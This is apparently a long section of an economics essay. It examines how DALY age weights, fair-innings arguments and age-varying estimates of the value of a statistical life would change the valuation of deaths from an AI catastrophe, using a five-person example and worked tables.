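Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of age-weighting unacceptable. As Fox-Rushby summarises their case, a year of life should have the same value at any age. They also asked why anyone who weights people by social role should stop at age. Occupation and tax bracket also partly reflect social role, and few people would want a health ministry to weight lives by those. Age is also only a rough guide to who looks after whom. The DALY gave a childless 35-year-old a weight of 1.43 and a 65-year-old grandmother bringing up three orphans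 a weight of 0.80.

Anand and Hanson also questioned the tuberculosis managers' answers and wanted to know exactly what the managers had been asked. People who say that a death at 25 is worse than one at 60 may be thinking of lost earnings. They may also value the later years less because old people are so often ill. The DALY already counts illness separately, so in that case the age weights would count it twice. Tsuchiya reviewed the literature in 1999 and found limited evidence that people value health differently at different ages, and very little for any particular set of weights.

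Brock objected in 1998 that health care is mostly for the patient's own sake, and that favouring people with dependants discriminates against those with few ties. But Brock also gave the best reason for weighting by age and not by income or ethnicity, which is that people can expect to pass through every stage of life but not through every income or ethnic group. A rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds can therefore treat each person equally over a whole life. Fox-Rushby notes that Murray never developed this argument.

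### How the weights disappeared

The age weights went out of use gradually. *The Burden of Disease and Mortality by Condition*, by Mathers, Lopez and Murray, describes the estimates for 2001 used in a 2006 book on health priorities in poorer countries. Those estimates kept the 3% discount rate but left out the age weights, which WHO had still applied in its own results for 2000 to 2002. The 2004 update of the burden study used the weights again, according to an old WHO web page, *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*. WHO published that update in three versions: with both adjustments, with discounting alone, and with neither ("no frills").

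The 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study dropped both discounting and age weights, apparently in response to Anand and Hanson's criticisms, and later rounds have left them out. The simpler unit also has a practical advantage for long illnesses, whose burden statisticians can estimate from either the new cases in a year or everyone who currently has the illness. According to the WHO page, the two methods give roughly the same result for DALYs without discounting or age weights but can differ a good deal with them.

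WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* also uses the plain unit. Under the current convention, the five people in the example lose a total of 224 years, and a year at 25 counts the same as a year at 75.

### Applying the weights to the five people

Murray's weights would change the loss as follows:

| Age | Years left | Age-weighted | Change | Discounted at 3% | Discounted and age-weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
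| 5 | 70 | 81.2 | +16% | 29.3 | 36.1 | +23% |
| 20 | 56 | 63.8 | +14% | 27.1 | 34.6 | +28% |
| 30 | 47 | 49.2 | +5% | 25.2 | 29.2 | +16% |
| 45 | 34 | 29.7 | −13% | 21.3 | 19.8 | −7% |
| 65 | 17 | 11.0 | −35% | 13.3 | 8.8 | −34% |
| **All five** | **224** | **234.9** | **+5%** | **116.2** | **128.5** | **+11%** |

Age-weighting reduces the weight of the 65-year-old's death by about a third in both versions, but it changes the totals much less. This is mostly because Murray chose the constant C so that gains at some ages would offset losses at others across the world's actual burden of disease, and they also nearly offset each other when everyone dies at once.

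They don't cancel completely, because ordinary disease falls more heavily on the old than a catastrophe that kills people of every age alike does. Discounting widens the gap because it emphasizes the next few decades, when the three youngest people will live through their most heavily weighted years.

The rise would disappear if an analyst followed Murray's rule and recalculated C for this pattern of deaths. C would be about 0.158 without discounting and 0.150 with it, and the totals would be 224 and 116.2 by construction. The rise also disappears if the analyst sets the price of a weighted year so that the five people's average VSL stays at $10 million. The catastrophe then costs $50 million, as before, but with discounting the cost of the 5-year-old's death rises from $12.6 million to $14.1 million and that of the 65-year-old's falls from $5.7 million to $3.4 million.

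So the 5% or 11% increase appears only if the analyst takes both C and the price of a year as given. Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses a price of $100,000 a year. Adding 5% to their $412 billion would give about $432 billion, but the true increase would probably be smaller because Americans are older than the world average. If they discounted the years at 3%, the age weights would raise the benefit from a little over $210 billion to perhaps $235 billion, still well short of the $400 billion cost.

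A population with different ages would give a somewhat different result. Without discounting, the weights would add 12% to the total for a country made up of only the three youngest people in the example, and take 8% off the total for a country of the three oldest. The effect also depends on when the catastrophe happens. For people alive today, the weights raise the loss by 5% if the catastrophe comes now and by 1% if it comes in ten years. They lower the loss by 4% if it comes in twenty years, because by then all five people in the example will have reached or passed the peak of the curve.

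Age weights can change the estimated burden more when a disease mostly affects one age group. *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients*, a study of sleeping sickness in three provinces of Zambia, found that they raised the undiscounted burden by 18%, from 285.2 DALYs to 336.1. About half of the original total came from four men who had died at an average age of 27. In Fox-Rushby's example of treating a 35-year-old woman for bipolar depression, age weights raise the discounted benefit only from 13.76 DALYs to 13.81.

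### Where the weights would matter

With age weights, the total depends more on whose VSL the analyst starts from. If $10 million is the VSL of the example's 30-year-old, the catastrophe costs $46.1 million when years are only discounted and $44.1 million when they are also age-weighted. If $10 million is the 45-year-old's VSL, age weights raise the cost from $54.5 million to $64.8 million. Starting from the 45-year-old instead of the 30-year-old therefore makes the total about 18% higher without age weights and about 47% higher with them.

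Jones's single representative American, who will be 50 when the catastrophe comes, runs into the same trouble. With equal years, that person's life is then worth $7.5 million, against an average of $8.7 million for the five people in the example. With age weights the figures are $6.6 million and $9.6 million, because the representative American has left the most heavily weighted years behind and today's children have not. In Jones's equation, the lower figure gives optimal spending of about 14.5% of GDP and the higher one about 18.5%. (As before, these percentages fit a 10% risk if the cost is counted in full.)

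Applying the weights to a VSL is open to objection because a VSL measures what people would pay for their own safety, whereas Murray's weights were largely meant to capture a person's importance to others. Combining the two assumes that people would pay more to stay alive at 25 than at 50 for the same reasons that society would value their survival more at 25, and the DALY curve is not evidence for that assumption.

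The weights also affect comparisons with programmes that help one age group. To match saving all five people, a programme for 65-year-olds would have to prevent 13.2 deaths without age weights and 21.3 with them. With discounting, those numbers are 8.7 and 14.6. A programme for 5-year-olds would have to prevent 3.2 deaths without age weights and 2.9 with them, or 4.0 and 3.6 with discounting. Age weights therefore make the case for AI safety more than 50% stronger relative to care for the elderly, but slightly weaker relative to childhood vaccines.

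### When carers and dependants die together

Whether to apply the age weights to a catastrophe depends on their purpose. Suppose a 30-year-old parent dies of malaria and leaves a 5-year-old child. The child has lost the parent's care and income but is not ill, so a count of lost life-years includes 47 for the parent and none for the child. The age weights raise the parent's total from 47 to 49.2, or from 25.2 to 29.2 with discounting. One can treat the increase as a proxy for the harm to the child.

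If an AI catastrophe kills both a child and the adult raising that child, the total already includes the child's loss of 70 years. Those 70 years assume that somebody would have brought the child up, so adding an amount for the lost care would count part of the same loss twice. Similarly, the 17 years lost by a 65-year-old assume that younger people would have kept running hospitals and paying for pensions. When everyone dies, nobody is left with unmet needs for the extra weight to represent.

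Caring for others may be part of what makes the middle of life valuable to the carers themselves, but that is a different argument from Murray's, and it is no reason to expect a peak at 25. Today's children would also have raised children of their own. Those future children don't count on a person-affecting view, and anyone who does want to count them should count each one as a whole life instead of adding a fraction to the value of the parent's.

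The productivity argument fails for much the same reason. A worker's output matters to the people who would have used it, and in an extinction they die too. What workers would have consumed themselves is already part of what their lives were worth to them.

Both arguments regain some force if the catastrophe leaves survivors. Suppose it kills four in ten people at every age, at random. Of the surviving children who had two parents, 48% would lose one and 16% would lose both. There would also be fewer grandparents and neighbours to take them in. But the survivors would have as many workers per dependant as before, because the deaths fell evenly across ages. Murray fitted the curve to a world in which people die one at a time and society carries on around them, so there is little reason to think it would measure this kind of harm correctly. It would be better to estimate what the survivors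 lose and add that directly.

Brock's argument about equal treatment over a whole life does not depend on survivors, so it still applies to extinction. But it shows only that weighting years by age need not be unfair, not which ages should count for more. It also relies on people living through all the stages of life, and a catastrophe would kill people at different stages. By Murray's weights, the 65-year-old has already had about 76 of the 87 weighted years in a full life, and the 5-year-old has had fewer than 2 out of 83. The DALY formula counts only the years ahead, so it does not reflect this difference.

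## Does the fair-innings argument make the death of everyone count for more or less?

Supporters of the fair-innings argument believe everyone has a claim to roughly a normal lifespan, so people who have not yet had one have a stronger claim to be saved than people who have. Philosophers and economists developed the argument for health services that cannot treat everybody, and they disagree about how to turn it into numbers. Some versions make the death of everyone look less bad than a plain count of life-years does, and others make it look worse.

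### A threshold at seventy

The best-known version of the fair-innings argument comes from Harris (1985), who was half opposed to it. In *The Value of Life*, he begins with what he calls the anti-ageist argument, a case against using age at all. He argues that people who want to go on living all value the same thing, the rest of their lives, and that none of them knows how long it will last. Cutting it short therefore does each of them the same injustice, whether they are 17 or 70. If a fire trapped a class of students and only some could be rescued in time, Harris thinks it would be invidious to shout "youngest first!"

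But it also seems unfair for someone who has had a long and happy life to get scarce treatment at the expense of someone much younger. Harris tries to respect both thoughts by setting a threshold at the traditional 70 years. In his view, anyone who dies before 70 has missed out on a reasonable share of life, while the years after 70 are "a sort of bonus", which a health service may cancel if it needs the resources to help others reach 70. Age makes no difference below the threshold, so if a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old both need the last place on a dialysis programme, the doctors should toss a coin.

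The 30-year-old could object that 40 years already seems a fairer innings than 30. But a 20-year-old could say the same to the 30-year-old, and the threshold would fall towards zero. Harris considers a reply he credits to Tom Sorrel, that living a full life may be like running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to run it, someone given four has no fairer a chance than someone given three, because neither can finish. Harris only partly accepts this, since people also value the part of life they have lived, and he settles for a deliberately vague rule. Doctors may prefer the younger patient when no reasonable person would doubt that one of the two is nearing old age and the other is not. That might put a 30-year-old ahead of a 65-year-old, but not ahead of a 40-year-old.

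Harris also limits the rule, which he calls "a counsel of despair", to cases in which it is impossible to save everyone who wants to live. In all other cases he returns to the anti-ageist argument. Preventing an AI catastrophe protects people of every age and does not require choosing between them, so on Harris's terms the loss in the five-person example is five deaths of equal weight.

Harris objects to counting life-years. He finds it invidious to let two 45-year-olds die to save one 15-year-old. He also argues that deaths do not reduce the total years of life in a stable or growing population, because other people replace those who die. This second argument fails for extinction, because nobody is left to replace the dead. It also fails on a person-affecting view, where a newcomer's years cannot make up for the years an existing person loses.

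### A sliding scale

The health economist Alan Williams turned the threshold into something closer to a formula. *Intergenerational Equity* (Williams 1997) starts from the same popular feeling, that people who die before reaching a normal lifespan have been cheated and people who exceed it are "living on borrowed time". But Williams counts health as well as length of life, so someone who has been seriously ill since childhood can reach 70 without having had a fair innings.

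Williams's weights are also graded. An analyst adds the QALYs a person has already had to those the person can still expect, and compares the sum with a normal lifetime's worth. The lower the sum, the more each extra QALY counts. How quickly the weight falls as the sum rises depends on how much total health people would give up to make lifetimes more equal, which is a matter of opinion. The weight does not drop suddenly at 70. Williams would therefore favour the 30-year-old over the 40-year-old, whereas Harris would give them equal chances. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) lists the two versions separately among six concepts under which a younger patient may come first even when she has no more to gain.

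Both versions are open to the charge of age discrimination. In the subtitle of *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, Wagland calls the argument "another attempt at an egalitarian justification of ageism". The American philosopher Norman Daniels gives the fullest answer in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). Like Brock, Daniels relies on the fact that people pass through every age. He asks how a prudent person would spread a fixed share of health care over their life without knowing their current age. Such a person might well give up some expensive treatment in old age for a better chance of reaching it.

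In an AI catastrophe, Daniels's planner has nothing to move from one age to another, but could still ask how much of the lifetime budget to spend on preventing it. In the five-person example, all five people would live past 70 without the catastrophe, but none of them will if it happens now. Few outcomes could be worse for someone whose main aim is to reach a normal age.

Another objection is that counting the years people have had may neglect the years they still stand to lose. This applies directly to Harris, who gives a 5-year-old and a healthy 60-year-old the same claim, although the 5-year-old is 65 years short of the threshold and the 60-year-old only ten.

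Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, count both. They base the argument on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, and apply it to whole lives. They value each person's lifetime well-being on a curve that flattens as it rises, so an extra year adds less to a long life than to a short one. In an example they take from the philosopher Greg Bognar, a single dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. If a lifetime of T years is worth √T, the drug is worth √30 − √20, or 1.01, to the younger patient and √80 − √70, or 0.58, to the older one.

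Adler and colleagues prove that if the curve bends in this way and two people have the same income and risks at each age, the younger takes priority whenever their expected gains in lifetime well-being are equal. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which relies on what each person would pay, doesn't guarantee this. In their simulation of the American population, a moderate curve favoured the young at every income and made income itself almost irrelevant. But under cost-benefit analysis, reducing the risk to someone near the top of the income distribution was generally worth more than twenty times as much as reducing it for someone near the bottom.

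### Three answers for the five people

Suppose that the catastrophe happens now, and set health aside. The table counts the loss in four ways.

| Age now | Age at death otherwise | All years lost | Years lost before 70 | Equal claims below 70 | Loss if T years are worth √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 1 | 6.42 |
| 20 | 76 | 56 | 50 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 30 | 77 | 47 | 40 | 1 | 3.30 |
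| 45 | 79 | 34 | 25 | 1 | 2.18 |
| 65 | 82 | 17 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| **All five** | – | **224** | **185** | **5** | **17.14** |

If only the years up to 70 count, the total falls by 17%, or by 14% (from 116 to 100) with discounting at 3%. This excludes 5 of the 5-year-old's 70 remaining years and 12 of the 65-year-old's 17. The cut-off is harsher than Harris's view, since he never suggests that later years are worthless. Nick Bostrom's full-cup view is closer to it, because it implies that years beyond about seventy add little value even to the person who lives them.

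The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) suggests that a fair innings may now be 80 years instead of the 70 that Harris used. With a threshold of 80, the five lose 222 years, almost the full 224, and with a threshold of 60 they lose only 140. Most of them would have died in their seventies, so the convention excludes few of their lost years at 80 and more as the threshold falls through that decade.

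The cut-off at 70 would matter to a programme whose benefits barely exceed its cost. It would lower Shulman and Thornley's $412 billion benefit to about $340 billion, which is less than the $400 billion cost of their package. The benefit would probably fall further because Americans are older than the five people in the example. But this assumes that the price of a year stays fixed at $100,000. That is hard to justify if the price comes from what people pay for their own safety, because they are presumably paying partly for their seventies and eighties. If the average VSL stays at $10 million, each year before 70 is worth $270,000 and the catastrophe in the example still costs $50 million.

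Giving everyone below 70 an equal claim changes nothing for these five people. The example understates the effect of this version because it includes nobody over 70, but such people make up less than a tenth of the world's population and have so few years left that excluding them would remove only about 2% of the life-years. The date of the catastrophe matters more. If it happens in ten years, the 65-year-old will be 75 and will have had a fair innings, so the number of equal claims will fall from five to four.

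### Why a priority weight gives no total

It is hard to say whether 17.14 is a large loss, because the number comes from a curve that Adler and colleagues would use only to rank policies, and doubling every value on the curve would leave the ranking unchanged. Unlike a count of five deaths or 224 years, 17.14 can be interpreted only after an analyst decides how much of it equals one ordinary year.

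A year is worth more on the curve when it lengthens a short life, so the loss measured in ordinary years depends on the length of life used to define the unit. Adding one year to a life of T years adds about 1/(2√T) to its value. For a life of 75 years that is 0.058, and dividing 17.14 by it gives a loss of about 297 ordinary years, a third more than 224. With the same curve and the same five deaths, a life of 40 years gives 0.079 and a loss of about 217, slightly less than 224. If the unit is a year added to a life of about 43 years, the total is 224 and the weighting seems to have no effect.

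One could argue for 75 years, since people expect to live about that long, or for 40, because many health programmes save people in middle age. A less arbitrary method is to find the lifespan that, if all five people had it, would be as good as their unequal lifespans. Without the catastrophe, this is 77.8 years. With the catastrophe, they die at 5, 20, 30, 45 and 65, which on the √T curve is as good as all five dying at 29.1. The loss is 48.7 years each, or 244 in all, which is 9% more than the plain count because the catastrophe makes lifespans very unequal as well as shorter.

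Steeper curves give larger numbers. In their simulation Adler and colleagues used a logarithm and a reciprocal, which they applied to lifetime well-being. Applied to years of life instead, they give the following:

| Value of T years | Share of loss, age 5 | Share of loss, age 65 | Total in years added to a 75-year life | Total in years added to a 40-year life | Total by equivalent equal lifespans |
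|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (no priority) | 31% | 8% | 224 | 224 | 224 |
| √T | 37% | 6% | 297 | 217 | 244 |
| log T | 47% | 4% | 434 | 231 | 266 |
| −1/T | 73% | 1% | 1,443 | 411 | 311 |

With the steepest curve, changing the unit alone raises the total from 411 to 1,443, so the larger number does not show that preventing a catastrophe is worth six times as much as economists thought. The shares in the table are the same in any unit, and they show that under a strong priority for the young, the whole calculation depends on the youngest person.

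If an analyst fixes the average VSL at $10 million, the unit is no longer a problem, and the weighting no longer changes the total. On the √T curve, the 5-year-old's death then counts as a loss of $18.7 million and the 65-year-old's as $2.9 million, compared with $15.6 million and $3.8 million when all years count equally.

### Prospects and outcomes

So far the √T calculation has compared the lifetimes people would have had with the ones they would end up with. Adler and colleagues call this approach *ex post* because it applies the curve to the lifetimes people actually have. They also consider an *ex ante* approach, which applies it to the lifetime each person can expect before anyone knows what will happen.

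The two approaches give very different results for a small risk of universal death. If the risk is 1%, the five people can still expect to live to between 75 and 82, nearly as long as they would without it. The 65-year-old has the longest expected lifespan, having already survived to 65, and so gets the least weight. But each of that person's years counts for only 4% less than one of the child's. Measured in years added to a 75-year life, the total is about 221, compared with 297 on the ex post approach. The steepest curve in the table lowers it only to 214. When people are judged by their prospects, the fair-innings argument has almost no effect on the value of preventing a catastrophe, because hardly anyone's prospects are bad.

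The same question arises with Williams's weights, which depend on a person's expected age at death. A 20-year-old dying in hospital can expect to live to about 20 and would get a large weight. A healthy 20-year-old who faces a 1% risk from AI can expect to live to about 75 and would get roughly the same weight as everyone else.

Adler and colleagues do not choose between the approaches, since each has a formal defect. An ex post planner may reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects, and an ex ante planner may prefer a policy even though another offers a better distribution of outcomes. The ex post approach seems closer to the original idea, because Harris's complaint was about lives that actually end early, and after an AI catastrophe it would be clear whose lives had. But it implies that a healthy child with a 99% chance of a full life already counts, in part, as a person who dies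 at 5.

### What health services do

No health service seems to use the fair-innings argument in full. Norway came closest in 2014, when a government committee proposed measuring the severity of an illness by how far a patient's lifetime total would fall short of 80 QALYs (Barra, Broqvist and colleagues, 2019, *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*). If we ignore ill health, the 5-year-old in the example would fall 75 QALYs short and the 65-year-old 15. *A new proposal for priority setting in Norway* gives the committee's goal as "the greatest number of healthy life years for all, fairly distributed".

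The proposal was poorly received, and the government appointed a second group. The Norwegian government's *Severity of illness and priority setting in Norway* (2015) summarises that group's report, which rejected the idea that health care should compensate people for past losses of health. The group argued that everyone who comes to the health service should have equal rights. It recommended *absolute shortfall*, the number of healthy years patients stand to lose in future, as the measure of severity. Illnesses fall into six classes, from those in which patients lose fewer than four healthy years to those in which they lose more than twenty. The health service would pay up to 275,000 kroner per healthy year gained in the least severe class and up to 825,000 in the most severe.

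Norway's parliament has approved absolute shortfall as the measure of severity, according to the government's *Summary and recommendations*. A 2025 white paper kept severity as one of three criteria, alongside benefit and cost. The white paper does not cover public health measures or crises, according to *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, a report by the parliament's health committee. A majority of the committee wanted a better estimate of what a healthy year costs the health service, because the current figure comes from an English model and has not been adjusted for inflation in ten years.

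England's method also counts only future health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for, used to give extra weight to treatments for people near the end of life. In January 2022 it replaced that rule with a severity modifier, which *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Gorrod and Dunning, 2026) describes. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024, updated September 2026) explains the calculation. Analysts work out absolute shortfall and *proportional shortfall*, the share of a patient's remaining QALYs that the illness would take away.

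| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. Wailoo describes an illness that strikes at 20, halves the quality of life and causes death at 70 instead of 80. Patients have 25 QALYs left when they could have had 60, a proportional shortfall of 0.58 and an absolute shortfall of 35. But NICE discounts at 3.5% a year, which reduces the absolute shortfall to about 13, so a treatment for the illness would get a weight of 1.2.

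These weights look likely to stay for now. In a written answer to Parliament (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS*, 2026), a minister said that NICE had reviewed the modifier in 2024 and found it "operating as intended". Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues examined whether it would also suit clinical guidelines in *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*. NICE has also consulted members of the public and commissioned research on their preferences, which could lead to a revision.

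Ehlert, a researcher at Uppsala University, says that the Netherlands uses proportional shortfall and that no country uses a lifetime measure in practice. Sweden's human dignity principle forbids priority by chronological age, and Barra and colleagues report that officials have generally taken this to rule out absolute shortfall as well.

Nobody designed these rules for an AI catastrophe, but if they were applied to one, neither would distinguish between the child and the 65-year-old. Sudden death takes away all of a person's remaining QALYs, so proportional shortfall is 1 at any age and all five people in the example would get England's weight of 1.7. Norway assesses the average loss in the group that a measure protects. For these five people, the average is 44.8 years before any allowance for illness, which is well inside the most severe category.

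The rules would, however, treat a person at risk differently from a person who is certain to die. Someone with a 1% chance of dying has an expected proportional shortfall of 0.01, and the average absolute shortfall for the five would be less than half a year. If officials used these expected shortfalls, the five would get no extra weight in England and would fall into Norway's least severe group. The value of a healthy year would therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 in England and 3 in Norway, depending only on whether officials looked at the risk or at the disaster itself.

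### When prevention competes with other programmes

Money for AI safety could have paid for something else, so funders again face the choice between age groups that Harris had in mind, though they are choosing between budgets instead of patients. The table shows how many deaths a programme for one age group would have to prevent to be worth as much as saving all five people.

| How the loss counts | Programme for 65-year-olds | Programme for 5-year-olds |
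|---|---|---|
| Deaths, or equal claims below 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Life-years | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| Years before 70 only | 37 | 2.8 |
| √T, ex post | 17.3 | 2.7 |

Compared with a plain count of life-years, the √T curve makes AI safety look about 30% better relative to care for 65-year-olds, and the cut-off at 70 makes it look nearly three times as good. Both make it look somewhat worse relative to programmes for small children. If the other programme treats people who are already over 70, then under the cut-off no number of their deaths would add up to one of the five. Harris quotes a scheme of this kind by Donald Gould, who would have spent nothing on prolonging the life of "a sick old man of 82".

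Gould's figures also suggest that ordinary deaths take far fewer years before the age of 70 than a catastrophe would. Denmark had 50,000 deaths a year, of which 20,000 were of people between 1 and 70. Those people lost a total of 264,000 years before the age of 70, or about 5 years per death when averaged over all 50,000. The catastrophe in the example takes 37 such years from each person. The comparison is rough, because the figures are decades old and Danes are older than the world average. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have had a fair innings, unlike most people who die in a rich country. Anyone who ignores the years after 70 should therefore want to move money from ordinary health care towards preventing catastrophes, unless the health care is mainly for the young.

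The ex ante approach favours people who are already in danger. A 5-year-old who will die without treatment has a much shorter expected life than a healthy 5-year-old who faces a small risk from AI. On the √T curve, saving two dying children is worth as much as preventing five deaths, on average, by reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Counting plain life-years, it would take 3.2 dying children to match those five deaths. Anyone who holds this version of the fair-innings argument therefore has a reason to fund a children's hospital before AI safety, even if the AI programme would save more years of life for the same money.

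## Does what people would pay to avoid a risk of death change with age?

Age weights and fair innings both start from a view about whose years ought to count for more. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people would pay for their own safety, so economists can ask the more factual question of whether a 65-year-old would pay as much as a 20-year-old for the same small cut in the risk of dying this year. The evidence is reasonable for working adults, disputed for older people and thin for children.

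### Why theory gives no single answer

Older people have fewer years to protect, which is a reason for them to pay less. But what they will pay also depends on what else they could do with the money. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, expresses the VSL as a ratio:

VSL = (gain in well-being from surviving the year) / (well-being lost for each dollar spent on safety).

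The value of survival and the value of an extra dollar can both fall with age. The 65-year-old in the five-person example has 17 years left, half as many as the 45-year-old. If all years are equally good and we ignore discounting, survival is worth half as much to the older person. But if an extra dollar also matters half as much to the older person, the two have the same VSL.

A dollar may well matter less late in life. Older people are more likely to die before they can spend it, and someone who lives on savings needs less money for 17 more years than for 34. The second reason is weaker for people with a pension, which pays for as long as they live. Giving up a dollar hurts young adults more because they earn little and usually can't borrow against the salary they expect at 45.

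Economists have modelled these forces over a whole life, and the results depend on the assumptions. If people can borrow freely against future earnings and discount the future at the market rate of interest, they spend the same amount every year. Their VSL is then proportional to their discounted remaining years of life, so it falls steadily with age. VSL tends to rise through early adulthood and fall later if people can save but not borrow, or if they can borrow but are patient enough to postpone much of their spending. In the models Hammitt reviews, the VSL at 40 ranges from two to more than ten times the VSL in people's seventies.

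Those results also depend on how people pay for retirement. *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2018) drops the common assumption that everyone turns all their savings into an income for life, and uses a model to measure how retirement policy changes the value of life.

### Evidence from wages

Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safer jobs that are otherwise similar, and many estimates of the VSL come from that difference. Aldy and Viscusi, in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008), used this pay difference to estimate how the VSL changes with age. They calculated how often workers of different ages died on the job in each American industry, and matched those risks to data on the pay of full-time workers from 1993 to 2000. They estimated how much extra pay went with extra risk, allowing for education, occupation,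 region, non-fatal injuries and other influences on wages.

In 2000, for example, workers aged 35 to 44 earned about 0.36% more for each additional yearly death per 100,000 workers. That was about $97 a year after tax, so 100,000 such workers would together receive about $9.7 million for accepting one additional expected death.

Most earlier studies assigned every worker in an industry the same risk of dying on the job, although older workers face a higher risk in almost every industry. Several also assumed that the effect of risk on pay changed linearly with age, which implied that workers' VSL became negative at some age between 42 and 60.

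Another problem with comparing people of different ages in the same year is that they were born at different times. People born later can expect higher lifetime incomes, so they tend to pay more for safety at any given age. Before Aldy and Viscusi corrected for this, their VSL estimates peaked at $8.3 million at age 39 and fell to $1.7 million at 62. After the correction, the estimates peaked at $7.8 million at 46 and were still $5.1 million at 62.

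Kniesner and Viscusi updated the corrected curve for inflation and growth in earnings. In 2022 dollars, it rises from $6.1 million at 18 to $14.3 million at 46 and then falls to $9.4 million at 62. They put the average VSL at $12 million, based on many pooled wage studies.

The data behind the smooth curve are very unsteady. Aldy and Viscusi's estimate for workers aged 45 to 54 was $1.8 million in 1993 and $8.7 million in 1999, and people's attitudes to death can't have changed that much in six years. The curve also leaves out everyone under 18 or over 62 and anyone without a full-time job. Half of Americans have retired by about 62, and those still working full-time are probably healthier than those who have stopped. The method relies on workers knowing how dangerous their jobs are.

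### The price of a year

The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the VSL at a given age divided by the discounted years of life left. At a discount rate of 3%, the VSLY averages $516,000 across Kniesner and Viscusi's curve. Hammitt and Tunçel found an average of $500,000 in a survey that asked people directly about gains in life expectancy.

If people valued every year equally and always had the same money to spend, the VSLY would be the same at every age. In the wage data, it varies about threefold. An 18-year-old American has about 60 years left, or 27.7 discounted years, so a VSL of $6.1 million is roughly $220,000 per year. The VSLY peaks at $686,000 at age 54 and is still higher at 62 than at 39. Among smokers, Viscusi and Hersch found that it kept rising with age, to $1.2 million for men aged 55 to 64 and $735,000 for women.

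This pattern is very different from the DALY's age weights, which peaked at 25. A 25-year-old may value the coming year just as much as a 54-year-old but have less money to spend on protecting it, so the pattern doesn't show that life is better at 54.

### Older people

Since wages reveal little about people over 62, researchers have mostly relied on surveys. Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 studies and found them split on whether older people would pay less. Hammitt reports that 26 of them met Krupnick's quality standards. In 14 of those, the VSL was significantly lower from 65 onwards, usually by 20% to 35%. The other 12 found no significant difference, or a higher VSL at older ages.

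*Age effects in mortality risk valuation* (2016) analysed a sample of 6,024 people using several kinds of statistical model. In all of them, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death rose with age and then fell. The fall occurred mainly among people with less education and income, which suggests that lack of money explains part of it.

*The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2024) looked instead at what retired Americans over 66 spent on medical care. If an extra $10,000 of care raises a patient's chance of surviving by 0.1 percentage points, the care costs $10 million per death prevented. A patient who pays a quarter of the bill, and chooses to spend that much and no more, reveals a VSL of $2.5 million. But sicker people spend more and die sooner, which can make care look useless. To get round this, Ketcham and colleagues used data on people who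 had moved house to measure how much spending depends on the treatments available in each region.

Their average VSL at 67 was just under $1 million, about a tenth of what Kniesner and Viscusi's curve gives for 62-year-olds. It fell further with age and was higher for people in better health. The estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about $5 million for people in their late sixties, is well below the wage figure. The average value per year of life was only about $70,000.

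Ketcham and colleagues tested whether their results were affected by doctors and relatives making many of these decisions, or by patients not understanding what they were buying. These factors changed the main estimates by less than 10% on average. But Kniesner and Viscusi cite an American survey about asthma treatments in which the VSL was $9.4 million at age 66 and did not fall below $5 million until people were in their eighties. With results this far apart, relying on any single number for people over 65 would be unwise.

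### Children

Children have almost no money of their own, and the law keeps them out of dangerous jobs, so researchers study what parents pay to protect them. The results Kniesner and Viscusi collect from actual purchases are inconsistent. One study of car seats put the VSL of a child under five at $1.4 million. Another put it between $6.4 million and $11.5 million, which is within the range of $3.8 million to $17.2 million that the same study found for adults who wear seat belts. Car prices implied about the same VSL for children as for adults. Sales of bicycle helmets implied a lower VSL for children, but that may only be because adult helmets cost more.

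In surveys, parents often put a higher value on reducing risks to children than to adults. In an American survey about pesticides in food, parents valued a child's life at $12 million to $15 million and an adult's at $6 million to $10 million. But when researchers repeated the survey in France, in one version of the analysis parents valued a child's safety at 2.6 times their own and that of other adults in the household at 2.5 times their own. That looks more like concern for the rest of the family than a special value on youth. Kniesner and Viscusi conclude that the evidence does not justify a higher VSL for children.

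### Three ways to price the five people

The table applies American figures to the five-person example, comparing a uniform VSL of $12 million, a constant VSLY of $516,000 and the wage curve. The wage-curve values at ages 20, 30 and 45 come from a cubic curve, the form Aldy and Viscusi used, drawn through the published points. The 5-year-old gets the curve's value at 18 and the 65-year-old its value at 62.

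| Age | Uniform VSL | Constant VSLY | Wage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12.0 million | $15.0 million | $6.1 million |
| 20 | $12.0 million | $13.9 million | $7.1 million |
| 30 | $12.0 million | $12.9 million | $11.0 million |
| 45 | $12.0 million | $10.9 million | $14.3 million |
| 65 | $12.0 million | $6.8 million | $9.4 million |
| **Mean** | **$12.0 million** | **$11.9 million** | **$9.6 million** |

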